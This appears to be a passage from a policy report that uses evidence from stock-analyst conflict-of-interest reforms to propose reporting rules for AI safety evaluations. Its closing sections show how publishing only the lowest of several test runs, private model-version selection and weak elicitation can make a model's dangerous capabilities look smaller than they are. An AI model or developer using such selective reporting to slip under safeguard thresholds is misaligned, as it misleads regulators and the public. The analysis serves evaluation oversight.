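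Part of the loss probably came from the shorter scale. Analysts could once inform clients by moving a stock from "buy" to "strong buy", but a three-grade scale doesn't register that change. Sell ratings also lost some of their force as they became common. An analyst who issues a sell when only 2% of ratings are sells is likely to antagonize the company's managers, and so has good reason to be sure. If the share is 17%, some sells are just the least attractive stocks in a decent industry.

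The loss matters less for small investors, who tended to take ratings literally. A plain "sell" may give a professional no new information but still keep a small investor from holding the stock for another year. Ratings could therefore give the market less information overall while misleading fewer people, and a measure based on share prices would capture only the first effect.

Kadan and colleagues also found that affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings, though they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Disclosure alone can't explain this change, because the 2002 rules also stopped banks from paying analysts for particular deals.

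### Forecasts, and the problem of timing

Nobody knows what percentage of ratings would be buys if analysts were unbiased, but earnings forecasts can be checked against actual earnings. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri studied about 1.6 million forecasts of annual earnings at 7,315 American companies for the fiscal years 1996 to 2006. They measured bias as the forecast minus the actual earnings per share, divided by an earlier share price. For example, if an analyst forecasts $3 a share, the company earns $2 and the earlier share price was $50, the bias is 2%.

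| When analysts made the forecasts | Average bias | Change from the first period, after adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Before Regulation FD | 1.72% | |
| From Regulation FD to December 2002 | 1.97% | −0.24 points |
| After December 2002 | 0.41% | −0.96 points |

The unadjusted bias was slightly higher after Regulation FD because of the 2001 recession. Among companies whose financial year ended in December, analysts' earnings forecasts for 2001 averaged 3.7% of the share price, while actual earnings were only 0.7%. An honest analyst who failed to foresee the recession would seem to have inflated forecasts to please companies. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri therefore adjusted for economic growth, company losses and many other factors, and found that the bias fell by 0.24 points.

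The fall was concentrated among small companies and those with few analysts, where a private briefing would have been most valuable, so the explanation is plausible. But the direction of this result depends on the adjustments, so it deserves less confidence than the later drop, which is large with or without them. The median forecast for 2004 to 2006 had almost no bias.

The reason for the later drop is less obvious. In the early 1990s, affiliated and unaffiliated analysts had made nearly the same forecasts of current-year earnings, so banking business wasn't a very likely source of the bias. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri suggest that the reforms affected everyone. Analysts at smaller firms may have feared an investigation, or seen that optimism would no longer get them a job at a big bank. This is possible, but company earnings also recovered strongly in 2004, and if they recovered by more than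 the adjustments allow for, forecasts would look less biased than they were.

Even if the reforms caused the drop, nobody can say which one did. The NASD and Exchange rules, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a broad law on corporate conduct), the Global Settlement and Regulation AC all arrived between July 2002 and April 2003. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri got much the same result when they moved their dividing line from the announcement of the settlement back to the start of the NASD rule. This makes the drop more credible, but it also means they can't use the data to separate the effects of the rule and the settlement.

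The effect of the 2002 disclosure rules is hard to isolate because they covered practically every American firm that published research, leaving no good comparison group. Researchers can only compare banks inside the settlement with banks outside it, and both groups had the same basic disclosure duties. Some of the fall in buy ratings would also have happened without any new rules, because analysts tend to like stocks that have recently risen, and there were fewer of those after 2000.

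A more recent study supports the view that analysts became more even-handed. In *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News After Regulation FD*, Chen and Palmon (2022) repeated and extended a 2006 study of how analysts changed their ratings after major news. They confirmed that before 2000 analysts downgraded more often than they upgraded after very bad news. After the reforms, ratings responded more symmetrically to good and bad news, which Chen and Palmon take as a sign that analysts were less biased in releasing what they knew. They also found that even under Regulation FD, analysts still reacted to major news as if they had private information. Perhaps some managers kept sharing information privately, or perhaps analysts found it through their own research. This study, too, covers the reforms together and can't separate their effects.

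### Warning people about a conflict

The 2002 rules made banks disclose conflicts as well as ratings, but disclosing a conflict may not help. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. An estimator saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, earning more for a better guess. An adviser had a closer look and sent the estimator a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

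| How the adviser earned more | Adviser's average suggestion (approximate) | Estimator's average guess (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.50 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

When advisers had to disclose the conflict, they raised their suggestions by about $4. Estimators became more suspicious but allowed for only about $3 of the increase, so they guessed higher and earned less than estimators who had no warning. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice and exaggerated to make up for it, or may have felt that it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned.

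Later experiments confirmed part of this and found limits to the rest. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after hearing of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing seemed like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private, as readers of research reports usually do. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down conflicts of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and their advice improved. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when recipients could punish a biased adviser.

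The coin-jar result doesn't obviously carry over to Wall Street. *Brokers' Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations* (Chen and Chen, 2013) found that banking clients' share of buy ratings fell at 50 large brokers between 2003 and 2011. One might expect that share to grow if disclosure had made analysts feel free to exaggerate. But unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, those analysts worked under separation rules and had rivals who rated the same stocks. The experiment is probably a better guide to cases where a warning is the only safeguard.

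### Conflicts compared with complete sets of ratings

Readers can learn from a conflict statement which way the advice may lean, but not how far. The developer's name on the cover of every system card serves as a kind of conflict statement. A bank can improve its statement only by giving up the client, so an honest analyst and a dishonest one at the same bank will print the same statement. The percentages of buy, hold and sell ratings show how the bank has behaved, and it can improve them by behaving differently. Banks rushed to adopt new rating systems in September 2002, which suggests they cared how those percentages looked.

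The percentages also helped to predict whose advice was worth following. Barber and colleagues found that stocks upgraded to buy by the brokers with the smallest share of buy ratings outperformed those upgraded by the brokers with the largest share. The average difference was half a percentage point a month, or about 6% over a year. Downgrades were more valuable, by nearly as much, when they came from the brokers with the largest share, so in both cases the more valuable rating change went against the broker's usual habit.

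That pattern seems to have changed once publication was compulsory. Chen and Chen found that the share of buy ratings gradually rose again between 2003 and 2011, and that a high share was no longer a bad sign. Brokers with a high share made more accurate earnings forecasts, and their first-time buy ratings did better, apparently because they had chosen better companies to cover. The bias now showed in the other published figure, the percentage of buy-rated companies that were banking clients. Brokers with a high percentage made less profitable upgrades to buy and less accurate forecasts.

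The most useful number therefore connected a bank's conflict to its ratings, which neither a statement of the conflict nor a count of buy ratings can do alone. But Chen and Chen also found that investors didn't fully understand the percentages, so the rule probably worked more by embarrassing banks than by helping investors interpret the ratings. Nobody has run a test in which some banks disclose only their conflicts and others only their ratings, so the case for disclosing ratings rests on the timing in 2002 and on what the percentages predicted.

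Even a complete set of ratings covers only the companies a firm has chosen to rate. The NASD's rule partly addressed this by requiring a firm that dropped a company to publish a final report, as detailed as the earlier ones and with a final rating, or explain why it was stopping. The current rule, FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, keeps that duty. It also requires firms to state the time horizon of each rating, which the old "buys" had lacked, making them hard to prove wrong. But it doesn't make a firm write about a company it has never covered.

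After the reforms, many analysts also began to name some stocks as "top picks", which the published percentages would count as ordinary buys. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that the companies picked were more likely to be banking clients, though their stocks were also better investments on average than ordinary buys. Unlike small investors, institutions could tell the good picks from the bad ones.

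## What separating research from investment banking changed and cost

The disclosure rules of 2002 left economists without a good comparison group, but the Global Settlement applied to only twelve banks, so economists could compare them with others. After the settlement, analysts at the twelve banks lost most of their bias towards clients, while analysts at other large banks kept theirs. This is the best evidence that separating research from investment banking works. But the twelve banks had also just paid large penalties, which may explain some or all of the change.

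### What the banks agreed to

On 28 April 2003, regulators announced settlements with Bear Stearns, Credit Suisse First Boston, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Piper Jaffray, Salomon Smith Barney (part of Citigroup) and UBS Warburg. The SEC accused all ten of poor supervision, and accused Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney of publishing fraudulent research. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners settled on much the same terms in 2004.

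The first ten banks and two of their analysts paid about $1.4 billion, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. The banks' penalties and repaid profits came to $875 million, including the $100 million Merrill had already agreed to pay. Another $432.5 million went towards independent research for the banks' customers, and $80 million towards investor education. Jack Grubman, who had covered telecommunications companies for Salomon, paid $15 million and accepted a permanent bar from the industry.

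The settlement also required the banks to put analysts and bankers in physically separate departments, with separate budgets and managers. Analysts' pay had to depend in significant part on the quality and accuracy of their work. They could still give the bank their opinion of a share sale it was considering, but they couldn't help win the business. Every quarter, each bank had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts under their names.

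The general rules for all firms already required some separation between research and investment banking, and regulators had added more by 2005. The table compares the two sets of rules. It draws on *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| | General rules, 2002–2005 | Global Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' pay | Not based on specific banking deals | Not based on banking revenue at all, directly or indirectly |
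| Draft reports | Bankers could check the facts | Bankers couldn't review them |
| Which companies to cover | No express limit on bankers' influence | Bankers had no say |
| Pitches to win banking business | Analysts banned from mid-2003 | Analysts banned |
| Roadshows (presentations to sell a new share issue) | Analysts banned from 2005 | Analysts banned |
| Offices and research budget | No comparable rule | Physically separate offices; no input from bankers on the budget |
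| Supervision | Ordinary inspections | Ordinary inspections and an independent monitor |

The general rules were stricter than the settlement in a few ways, such as banning firms from retaliating against analysts who criticised banking clients and limiting analysts' personal trading. The settlement banks had to follow both sets of rules. Comparing them with other banks therefore measures only what the settlement added, which is less than the whole effect of separation.

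### How far the bias fell

Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) made that comparison in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*. They used recommendations from 1998 to 2009, according to Larocque's summary of the work, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*. They counted analysts as affiliated if their bank had underwritten the company's shares or bonds, or had advised it on a merger, whereas most earlier studies had looked mainly at share issues.

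The study compared each recommendation with the median recommendation of all the analysts who covered the same stock. On a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), an analyst who gives a stock 4 when the median is 3 has a relative recommendation of +1. The bias is the amount by which affiliated analysts' relative recommendations exceed those of unaffiliated analysts. A falling market has little effect on this measure, because if all the analysts become gloomier about a stock, the median falls too. This makes it much better than a count of buy ratings, which would have fallen after 2000 in any case.

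Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were biased at both the twelve settlement banks and the other banks. Afterwards, the bias at the settlement banks fell by as much as 81%. A fall of that size would reduce ratings of clients that were half a grade too high to about a tenth of a grade too high. At the other banks, affiliated analysts remained strongly biased, giving more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than unaffiliated analysts. The change from five grades to three doesn't explain the results.

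The settlement banks' remaining bias towards clients came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Analysts who joined later showed no such bias, and as they replaced the earlier analysts, it had disappeared by the end of 2009. At the other banks, old and new analysts were equally biased towards clients throughout.

This seems to contradict Kadan and colleagues, who found that affiliated analysts in general were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings. But their data ended in 2004, and they used a narrower definition of affiliation. A bank that had become careful about rating companies whose shares it had just sold might still have issued optimistic ratings for companies it advised on mergers.

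Guan, Lu and Wong (2011), in *Conflict-of-Interest Reforms and Investment Bank Analysts’ Research Biases*, also found a larger change at the settlement banks. They compared 1998–2001 with 2004–2007, using analysts at independent research firms as the reference group. The settlement banks' recommendations became significantly less optimistic relative to those of the research firms, but their earnings forecasts did not. This was largely to be expected, since affiliated analysts had inflated their forecasts less than their recommendations.

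Before the reforms, American analysts whose banks advised on a takeover tended to be more optimistic than other analysts about the companies involved. Over the 180 days around a takeover announcement, this extra optimism fell significantly more after the reforms in the United States than in countries the settlement didn't affect, including Britain and Australia. The results for the 90 days before the announcement were mixed. The foreign comparison group is also small, because few foreign analysts worked for a bank that was advising on a takeover. The comparison makes a worldwide change of mood an unlikely explanation, but it can't show which of the American reforms of 2002 and 2003 mattered, because it treats them all as one event.

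### Penalties and scrutiny as a rival explanation

Corwin and colleagues give the separation rules only part of the credit. They argue that the settlement also made biased research more expensive for the banks it punished. If a bank thinks a biased rating has a 1% chance of costing it $50 million in fines and lost customers, the rating must bring in more than $500,000 to be worth the risk. A bank that has just paid a fine and has a monitor reading its files will probably raise its estimates of both the chance and the cost.

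The penalties and the strictest separation rules hit the same banks at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but the way the bias disappeared gives some evidence. It kept shrinking for years after 2003 and was lowest among analysts who hadn't been there for the scandal. If fear of another fine were the only cause, one would expect a sharp fall in 2003, then a slow return as memories faded. The continued decline fits a lasting change in how the banks hired, trained and paid analysts, which separation would encourage. But managers afraid of another scandal might have hired more cautious people even without separation. The group of banks was also changing by the end of the period, because Lehman Brothers had collapsed and J.P. Morgan had bought Bear Stearns.

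Inspections suggest that the settlement banks mostly did as they had promised. Between 2005 and 2010, FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, inspected their compliance with the settlement 36 times and found problems in eight of those inspections, according to GAO. Five of the eight concerned disclosure. The most serious of the other three was probably a firewall that didn't block electronic messages between one bank's analysts and its bankers for almost nine months. Over the same years, FINRA found problems in 309 of 791 inspections under the general rules, most of them minor.

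FINRA also took ten enforcement actions over conflicts between research and banking. Five were against settlement banks, mostly for poor disclosure. Of the five against other firms, three were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with weaker separation at firms outside the settlement.

Even full compliance left some of the conflict in place. A settlement bank couldn't pay an analyst from banking revenue, but it could pay a bonus that depended on the whole firm's profits, much of which might come from banking. An analyst who drove away a client would then lose very little personally, far less than if the bank paid analysts for each deal, but everyone in the research department would still do better in a good year for bankers. Analysts and bankers could also meet outside the office. Two of the independent monitors admitted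 that physical separation couldn't prevent this, although they thought it reminded people that they weren't supposed to talk.

### What happened when the rules on contact were relaxed

In April 2012, Congress relaxed one part of the separation through the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which was meant to make it easier for smaller companies to go public. For companies with less than $1 billion in yearly revenue, the act let analysts at the underwriting banks attend pitch meetings, join the bankers in examining the company, and talk to potential investors at the bankers' request, all before the shares were sold. It didn't relax the rules on analysts' pay or the content of their reports.

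*The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) used this change to study the effect of contact. Contact might have helped investors, since analysts who sit in on the bankers' examination of a company should learn more about it. The study's sample included more than 1,000 companies that went public between 2004 and 2014 (University at Buffalo, 2018).

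Dambra and colleagues used two comparison groups, unaffiliated analysts (those at banks that weren't underwriting the sale) and all analysts of companies too large to qualify under the Act. They first measured how the gap in accuracy between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts of the smaller companies changed after the Act. Then they subtracted the change in the same gap at the larger companies. This would largely cancel out any general change in the market or in the characteristics of affiliated analysts.

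Affiliated analysts became less accurate after the Act. The error in their first earnings forecasts grew by an extra 0.42% of the share price, or about half a standard deviation. On a $20 share, that is about 8 cents. The forecasts also became more optimistic by a similar amount. Share prices reacted less to these analysts' first reports, so some investors evidently noticed.

Many investors didn't discount the reports enough. People who bought shares after the underwriters' analysts began coverage lost between 3% and 4% of their money by the company's next earnings announcement. Dambra and colleagues think small investors were probably buying from large ones, who had heard the analysts' opinions before the offering and could expect a favourable report to bring in buyers.

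The companies and banks seem to have done better. After the Act, optimistic research coincided with heavier trading and a larger increase in the offer price before the sale. This evidence is weaker, because Dambra and colleagues had to infer what analysts had said in private from the first reports they published afterwards. The popularity of a share sale may have made analysts optimistic, rather than their optimism making the sale popular.

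A securities law blog, Free Writings (2018), objected that it is hard to tell how much analysts' involvement changed. The objection is fair, because nobody outside the banks could see who attended which meetings. If many banks kept their analysts away even after the Act allowed them in, the effect on those who did attend must have been larger than the average suggests. Something else in the Act might also have contributed, although Dambra and colleagues tested several such explanations and thought them unlikely. The results apply to young, growing companies at the time they go public and may not hold for others.

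The JOBS Act makes it harder to believe that only penalties mattered in 2003. In 2012 Congress neither imposed nor lifted any penalties, and analysts still couldn't take a share of banking revenue, but their research got worse once they could join the bankers' meetings. Contact with bankers apparently matters even when analysts' pay doesn't depend on the deal. The charitable explanation is that someone who has spent weeks helping to prepare a company for the market finds it hard to be objective about it afterwards.

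### Star analysts who left

Separation also reduced analysts' pay. The best-paid analysts had earned much of their money by helping bankers, and banks could no longer pay them for it. At one large bank, the median analyst's bonus fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, while the median salary stayed near $175,000. The end of the stock boom would have reduced bonuses anyway.

In *Regulations and brain drain*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2019) studied star analysts, meaning those whom fund managers had voted onto an annual list in the magazine *Institutional Investor*. An average of 5.1% of the stars at investment banks left the business of selling research each year from 1995 to 2001, compared with 11.8% from 2004 to 2007.

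Stars at firms with little or no investment banking left at almost the same rate in both periods, 12.5% and 12.4%. Stars at banks were also more likely to leave if they covered an industry that generated high banking fees. Both results suggest that the loss of banking money caused some of the departures, and Li and colleagues adjusted for investors' mood and each bank's underwriting fees. But departures peaked at 14.3% in 2002, before the settlement, so the collapse of the market probably contributed too.

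Many of the star analysts who left kept analysing stocks for new employers. Among those who left, the share who went to hedge funds, private equity firms or venture capital firms rose from 24.1% to 31.1%. These firms could use the research for their own trading, and the public no longer saw it.

The public's loss is harder to estimate. Share prices had reacted more to the departing stars' recommendations and forecast changes than to those of their replacements or of other analysts covering the same companies, which suggests that the stars knew more. However, stars at investment banks were slightly less likely than other analysts there to rank in the top tenth for accurate earnings forecasts, and before the reforms they were more optimistic.

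The research that remained wasn't obviously better. A rule can stop analysts from shading their opinions without making those opinions more useful. Guan and colleagues found that the settlement banks' buy recommendations became less profitable to follow, while their hold and sell recommendations improved, but not significantly. Investment banks' earnings forecasts also became less accurate relative to those of other firms. Three of the ten studies GAO reviewed examined the profits from following recommendations, and only one of those found an improvement.

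*The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* (2015), a doctoral thesis, found that after star analysts left, banks lost underwriting business in the industries those analysts had covered. It also found that newly listed companies in those industries faced a higher cost of capital because investors demanded a higher expected return, especially if the companies were hard to value. The thesis attributes this to inferior research. But if stars had previously helped to sell shares at inflated prices, some of the increase would be the end of an unfair advantage, and the people buying the shares might not regard it as a cost of the settlement, even though the companies would.

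### The dispute over small companies

Critics of the settlement say it left small companies without analysts. Suppose it costs a bank $50,000 a year to follow a company. Investors trade a large company's shares so often that commissions easily cover the cost. A small company's shares may earn the bank only $10,000 in commissions, so following it makes sense only if the bank hopes to underwrite its next share issue. Once the bank can no longer use research to win that business, it may drop the company.

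SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda blames the settlement in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), saying it is "not a coincidence" that Wall Street has produced much less research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies. The statement includes no figures to support a causal link.

The figures that Li and colleagues collected don't fit this account well:

| Year | Companies covered by investment banks |
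|---|---|
| 1995 | 5,024 |
| 1998 | 6,830 |
| 2003 | 4,735 |

Coverage fell by 31% between 1998 and 2003, so most of the fall came before the settlement could have had any effect. It then rose gradually until 2007, with the settlement in full force. The number of analysts at investment banks peaked at 3,536 in 2002, then fell by about 12% and stayed around 3,100 from 2004 to 2007.

These totals don't rule out some harm to small companies. Banks could have dropped many of them and added larger ones, or coverage might have recovered faster without the settlement. Some of the earlier fall may also have come from the general rules, since large banks dropped an average of 12% of their stocks when they adopted new rating systems in 2002. But the collapse of the internet boom also destroyed many companies and much of the trading that paid for research. To show that the settlement hurt small companies,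 a study would have to separate its effect from these other causes, for instance by comparing how settlement banks and other banks treated the same small companies.

Reduced analyst coverage of small companies became a lasting problem. In *Time to Move On*, Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, cites a 2022 study by SEC staff confirming that coverage had shrunk, particularly for smaller companies. Although Cook wanted to end the settlement, he attributes the decline to "a variety of factors".

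### The independent research that few people read

The settlement required each bank to buy research from at least three independent firms for five years and offer it free to its customers, so that they would see a second opinion next to the bank's own. An outside consultant chose the research so that the bank couldn't pick a firm that always agreed with it.

Few small investors looked at the independent research. In one year, just 16 opened the reports on Credit Suisse's website, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Marketplace's *Unbiased stock info may get scarcer* (2009). Independent research accounted for less than 1% of visits to Lehman Brothers' website, according to consultants' reports quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants*. Merrill Lynch had spent $13 million on the research and received little feedback from investors, although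 its consultant thought that people were using the reports "extensively". Website visits miss anyone who got the research from a broker, so the true readership was probably larger, but it still seems very small for $432.5 million.

The quality of independent research was also in doubt. Guan and colleagues found that after the reforms, independent firms issued more optimistic forecasts and recommendations than investment banks did. The independent firms' forecasts were no more accurate, and their recommendations were no more profitable. An analyst with no banking clients still has incentives to be optimistic, such as staying on good terms with company managers.

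The money helped some independent firms grow. Morningstar, a research company in Chicago, used it to pay for part of its coverage of about 2,000 stocks. But the duty to buy the research expired for most of the banks in July 2009, and by 2012 independent research was struggling, according to a Reuters report that Posner describes in *Independent Analyst Research Fades*. Customers who had ignored the reports when they were free were unlikely to start paying for them.

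Institutional Investor's *Settling for Nothing* quotes Jacob Zamansky, a lawyer who had won $400,000 from Merrill Lynch for an investor who followed Henry Blodget's advice, on the settlement as a whole: "I don't think it has made much of a difference for individual investors." This is about right for the independent research, but too harsh if one counts the fall in bias at the settlement banks, since small investors were the most likely to take an inflated rating literally.

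### Paying for research separately in Europe

The American settlement did not remove the conflict of interest created by trading commissions. Brokers have traditionally given research to fund managers and recovered the cost through commissions on trades. Analysts whose research is funded this way have a reason to encourage trading, and so to favour buy recommendations over sell recommendations. The settlement made research more dependent on these commissions by cutting off money from investment banking.

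In January 2018 the European Union addressed this conflict with rules known as MiFID II, which required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading, either out of their own profits or from a research budget charged to clients. Managers could then see what each broker's research cost and stop buying what they didn't want. As in America, the danger was that nobody would pay for research on small companies.

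Britain and the EU later relaxed the rule, largely because of that danger. In 2024 Britain, which had kept the rule after leaving the EU, again let fund managers combine the two payments, subject to conditions. The EU agreed to a similar change the same year. The reversal shows how worried officials were about coverage, but doesn't prove that the rule had caused the problem. It is also weak evidence about the effects of separating research from banking, since the European rule concerned who paid for research and how, not whether analysts worked with bankers.

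### The end of the settlement

The settlement allowed the banks to ask for changes after five years, and in 2009 they asked a federal court to remove most of the terms on separation, arguing that the general rules now served much the same purpose. The SEC agreed, and in March 2010 the court accepted every change but one. It rejected a proposal to let analysts and bankers discuss market and industry trends without a chaperone from the legal or compliance department. The judge called the proposal counterintuitive and thought it would undermine the separation.

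The terms that survived were mostly the ones with no equivalent in the general rules. Analysts and bankers still needed separate offices, bankers couldn't influence the research budget or which companies analysts covered, and the two groups could discuss the merits of a deal only with a chaperone present. GAO worried that customers of other firms lacked these protections, and in 2012 it recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to extend them to the whole industry. FINRA's officials objected that extending them would be expensive for small firms that had done nothing wrong.

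FINRA replaced the general rules with Rule 2241, which took effect in 2015. It bans bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and bans analysts from soliciting banking business. It also requires firms to set up barriers between the two groups, but lets each firm decide much of the detail. In some respects it goes further than the settlement. For instance, firms mustn't give favoured customers early access to research, and they must manage all conflicts of interest, not just those involving banking. But according to Dambra and colleagues, FINRA's new rules also extended some of the JOBS Act's freedoms to larger companies.

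The banks asked the court in June and December 2025 to end the remaining terms. The SEC (2025) consented on 5 December, citing Rule 2241 and the public interest, and the court later approved the change.

The banks' main argument was that a second set of rules for a few firms added costs without protecting anyone. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, lists some seemingly harmless things that the settlement banned and Rule 2241 allows. A banker couldn't ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers, or tell an analyst that a client wanted an introduction. The first ban does sound silly, but the second is less obviously so, because an analyst may ask a client's managers gentler questions if the client's banker is listening.

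Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that ending the settlement could make analysts corrupt again, and he particularly defended the chaperones. Cook replied that FINRA's rules cover more than 250 other firms as well as the settlement banks. In 2014, FINRA used its own rules to punish several settlement banks and one other firm whose analysts had improperly helped them compete for the same share sale. The settlement hadn't prevented this. The case is good evidence that the general rules can catch misconduct, but it doesn't show how much misconduct the settlement prevented at other times.

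The best evidence for Levitt's view is that the general rules alone failed to remove the bias at other large banks up to 2009. Rule 2241 may work better, since it is stricter than the rules those banks followed and no longer lets bankers check drafts. But the JOBS Act result suggests that contact can bias analysts even when their pay doesn't depend on a deal, and the SEC has now made contact easier. Regulators could have tested Rule 2241 first, by checking whether analysts at banks outside the settlement had stopped favouring clients after 2015. If they hadn't, there would have been little reason to expect the rule to be enough for the banks in the settlement.

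The rules may loosen further. FINRA is reviewing its research rules as part of a wider effort to help companies raise money, and Cook announced a round table with member firms to discuss the rules. If the old bias returns at the former settlement banks, it will probably return slowly, because most of their analysts have spent their whole careers with research separated from investment banking.

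## Which reporting rules would counter skew in AI evaluations

The evidence from stock research is useful for AI only as far as developers resemble banks. They resemble banks in the way that caused the trouble on Wall Street, because the assessor gains from a favourable result and readers can't check it. Other differences between the two weaken some lessons of 2002 and 2003 and strengthen others.

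### How far the comparison holds

A system card is closer to a company's accounts than to an analyst's opinion, because the developer is reporting on its own model. Readers therefore learn almost nothing new from a disclosure that the developer has a stake in the result. Separating testers from engineers is also harder than separating analysts from bankers, because analysts could value a company without talking to bankers, while testers need the engineers' help to draw out a model's full capabilities.

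The rules for company accounts offer a different remedy. A public company writes its own accounts in a standard form, which makes a missing item easy to spot, and an outside auditor checks them. American auditors must also describe in writing, every year, any relationship that might affect their independence, as Charnock and colleagues point out. This difference strengthens the case for standard figures and outside evaluators, and weakens the case for conflict statements on system cards.

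Dangerous outcomes are also rare and slow to appear. Analysts inflated their ratings, which had no deadline, much more than their earnings forecasts, which investors could soon check. A claim that a model can't help a novice make a weapon is more like a rating, because nobody may ever find out that it was wrong. Reputation is therefore likely to restrain developers even less than it restrained banks. The case for publishing summary figures is also weaker. Economists could show that a bank's percentages predicted whether its advice would make money, but nobody can check biology scores against outcomes in this way. Repeat testing partly makes up for this, because it can reveal a discrepancy without a catastrophe. METR, for example, once got a far higher score than Anthropic from the same Claude model.

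There are few evaluators, so readers can seldom compare two testers' results for the same model. Percentages are also less informative when there are few results. If a developer publishes 12 test results and reclassifies one, its share of alarming results changes by about 8 percentage points. The shortage of evaluators also makes the drawbacks of separation more worrying. When a star analyst left a bank, others could take over, but so few people can test advanced models that Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical.

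Finally, unlike stock ratings, some evaluation results are hazardous, which is a reason to show full results to a regulator rather than publish everything. But the hazard is mostly in the questions, the answers and the methods of attack. The Canadian AI safety institute similarly wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their purpose and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards, according to a summary from its British counterpart, UK AISI. The number of runs and their scores would nearly always be safe to publish.

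### Choosing among five runs

A developer can mislead readers a good deal just by choosing which honest results to publish. Suppose a model's true score on a test is 50%, and the developer must add safeguards if the score is 45% or more. Scores vary by chance between runs, with a standard error of 5 points. The threshold is one standard error below the true score, so a single run scores below it about 16% of the time.

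Now suppose the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score. If the runs are independent, the chance that all five reach 45% is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the lowest falls below the threshold 58% of the time. On average, the lowest score is about 1.16 standard errors below the true score, or about 44%. The developer has more than tripled its chance of avoiding the safeguards, even though the score it publishes is a real result.

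If the developer publishes all five runs, readers can average them. The average has a standard error of 5/√5, or 2.2 points, and falls below the threshold only about 1% of the time.

Real runs are seldom independent, because they often use the same questions, and an unlucky set of questions lowers all their scores. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how closely the scores of related models move together. The correlation was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one exam. These figures are for different versions of a model, not repeated runs of one version, but they give a plausible range to try in the example.

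| | Independent runs | Correlation of 0.46 | Correlation of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the lowest score | 44% | 46% | 48% |
| Chance that the lowest score is below 45% | 58% | 43% | 25% |
| Chance that the average of all five is below 45% | 1% | 9% | 15% |

When runs share most of their errors, the developer gains less by choosing which one to publish. Readers also gain less from seeing all of them, because five such runs contain little more information than one. New questions would help readers more than a sixth run on the same ones.

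Companies have made this kind of choice in public rankings, where they want a high score. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. It also describes an experiment in which two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between the copies.

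Publishing every run doesn't correct weak elicitation. Suppose poor prompts and missing tools lower every score by 10 points, so that scores centre on 40% instead of 50%. A single run would still reach a 45% threshold by luck 16% of the time, which might prompt a second look. The average of five independent runs would reach it only 1% of the time, so full publication would make readers more confident of the wrong answer. Counting only the highest of the five scores wouldn't solve the problem, because a model whose scores centred on 40% even with good elicitation would then reach the threshold 58% of the time.

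### Ten rules compared

The table gives rough judgments of how much each rule, if enforced, would counter selection at each of the four points where it can enter.

| Rule | Which tests are run | Elicitation | Which results are published | How results are described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every test run | Some | Little | Much | Little |
| Advance registration | Some | Some | Much | Much |
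| Fixed summary figures | Some | Little | Some | Much |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Redaction statements | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Notice of abandoned assessments | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| Limits on pay and on review before release | Some | Much | Some | Much |
| Evaluators' right to publish | Some | Some | Much | Much |
| Full results to a regulator, with a public summary | Little | Some | Much | Some |
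| Penalties | None alone | None alone | None alone | None alone |

### Lists, plans and standard figures

A list of all tests that are run would supply their total number, which all research on AI reporting lacks. A public register of trials allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to estimate in 2026 that about 30% of the trials probably covered by its reporting rules had no results posted (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). A list should also make a developer's silence more suspicious, which in Dye's model leaves less room to hide bad results.

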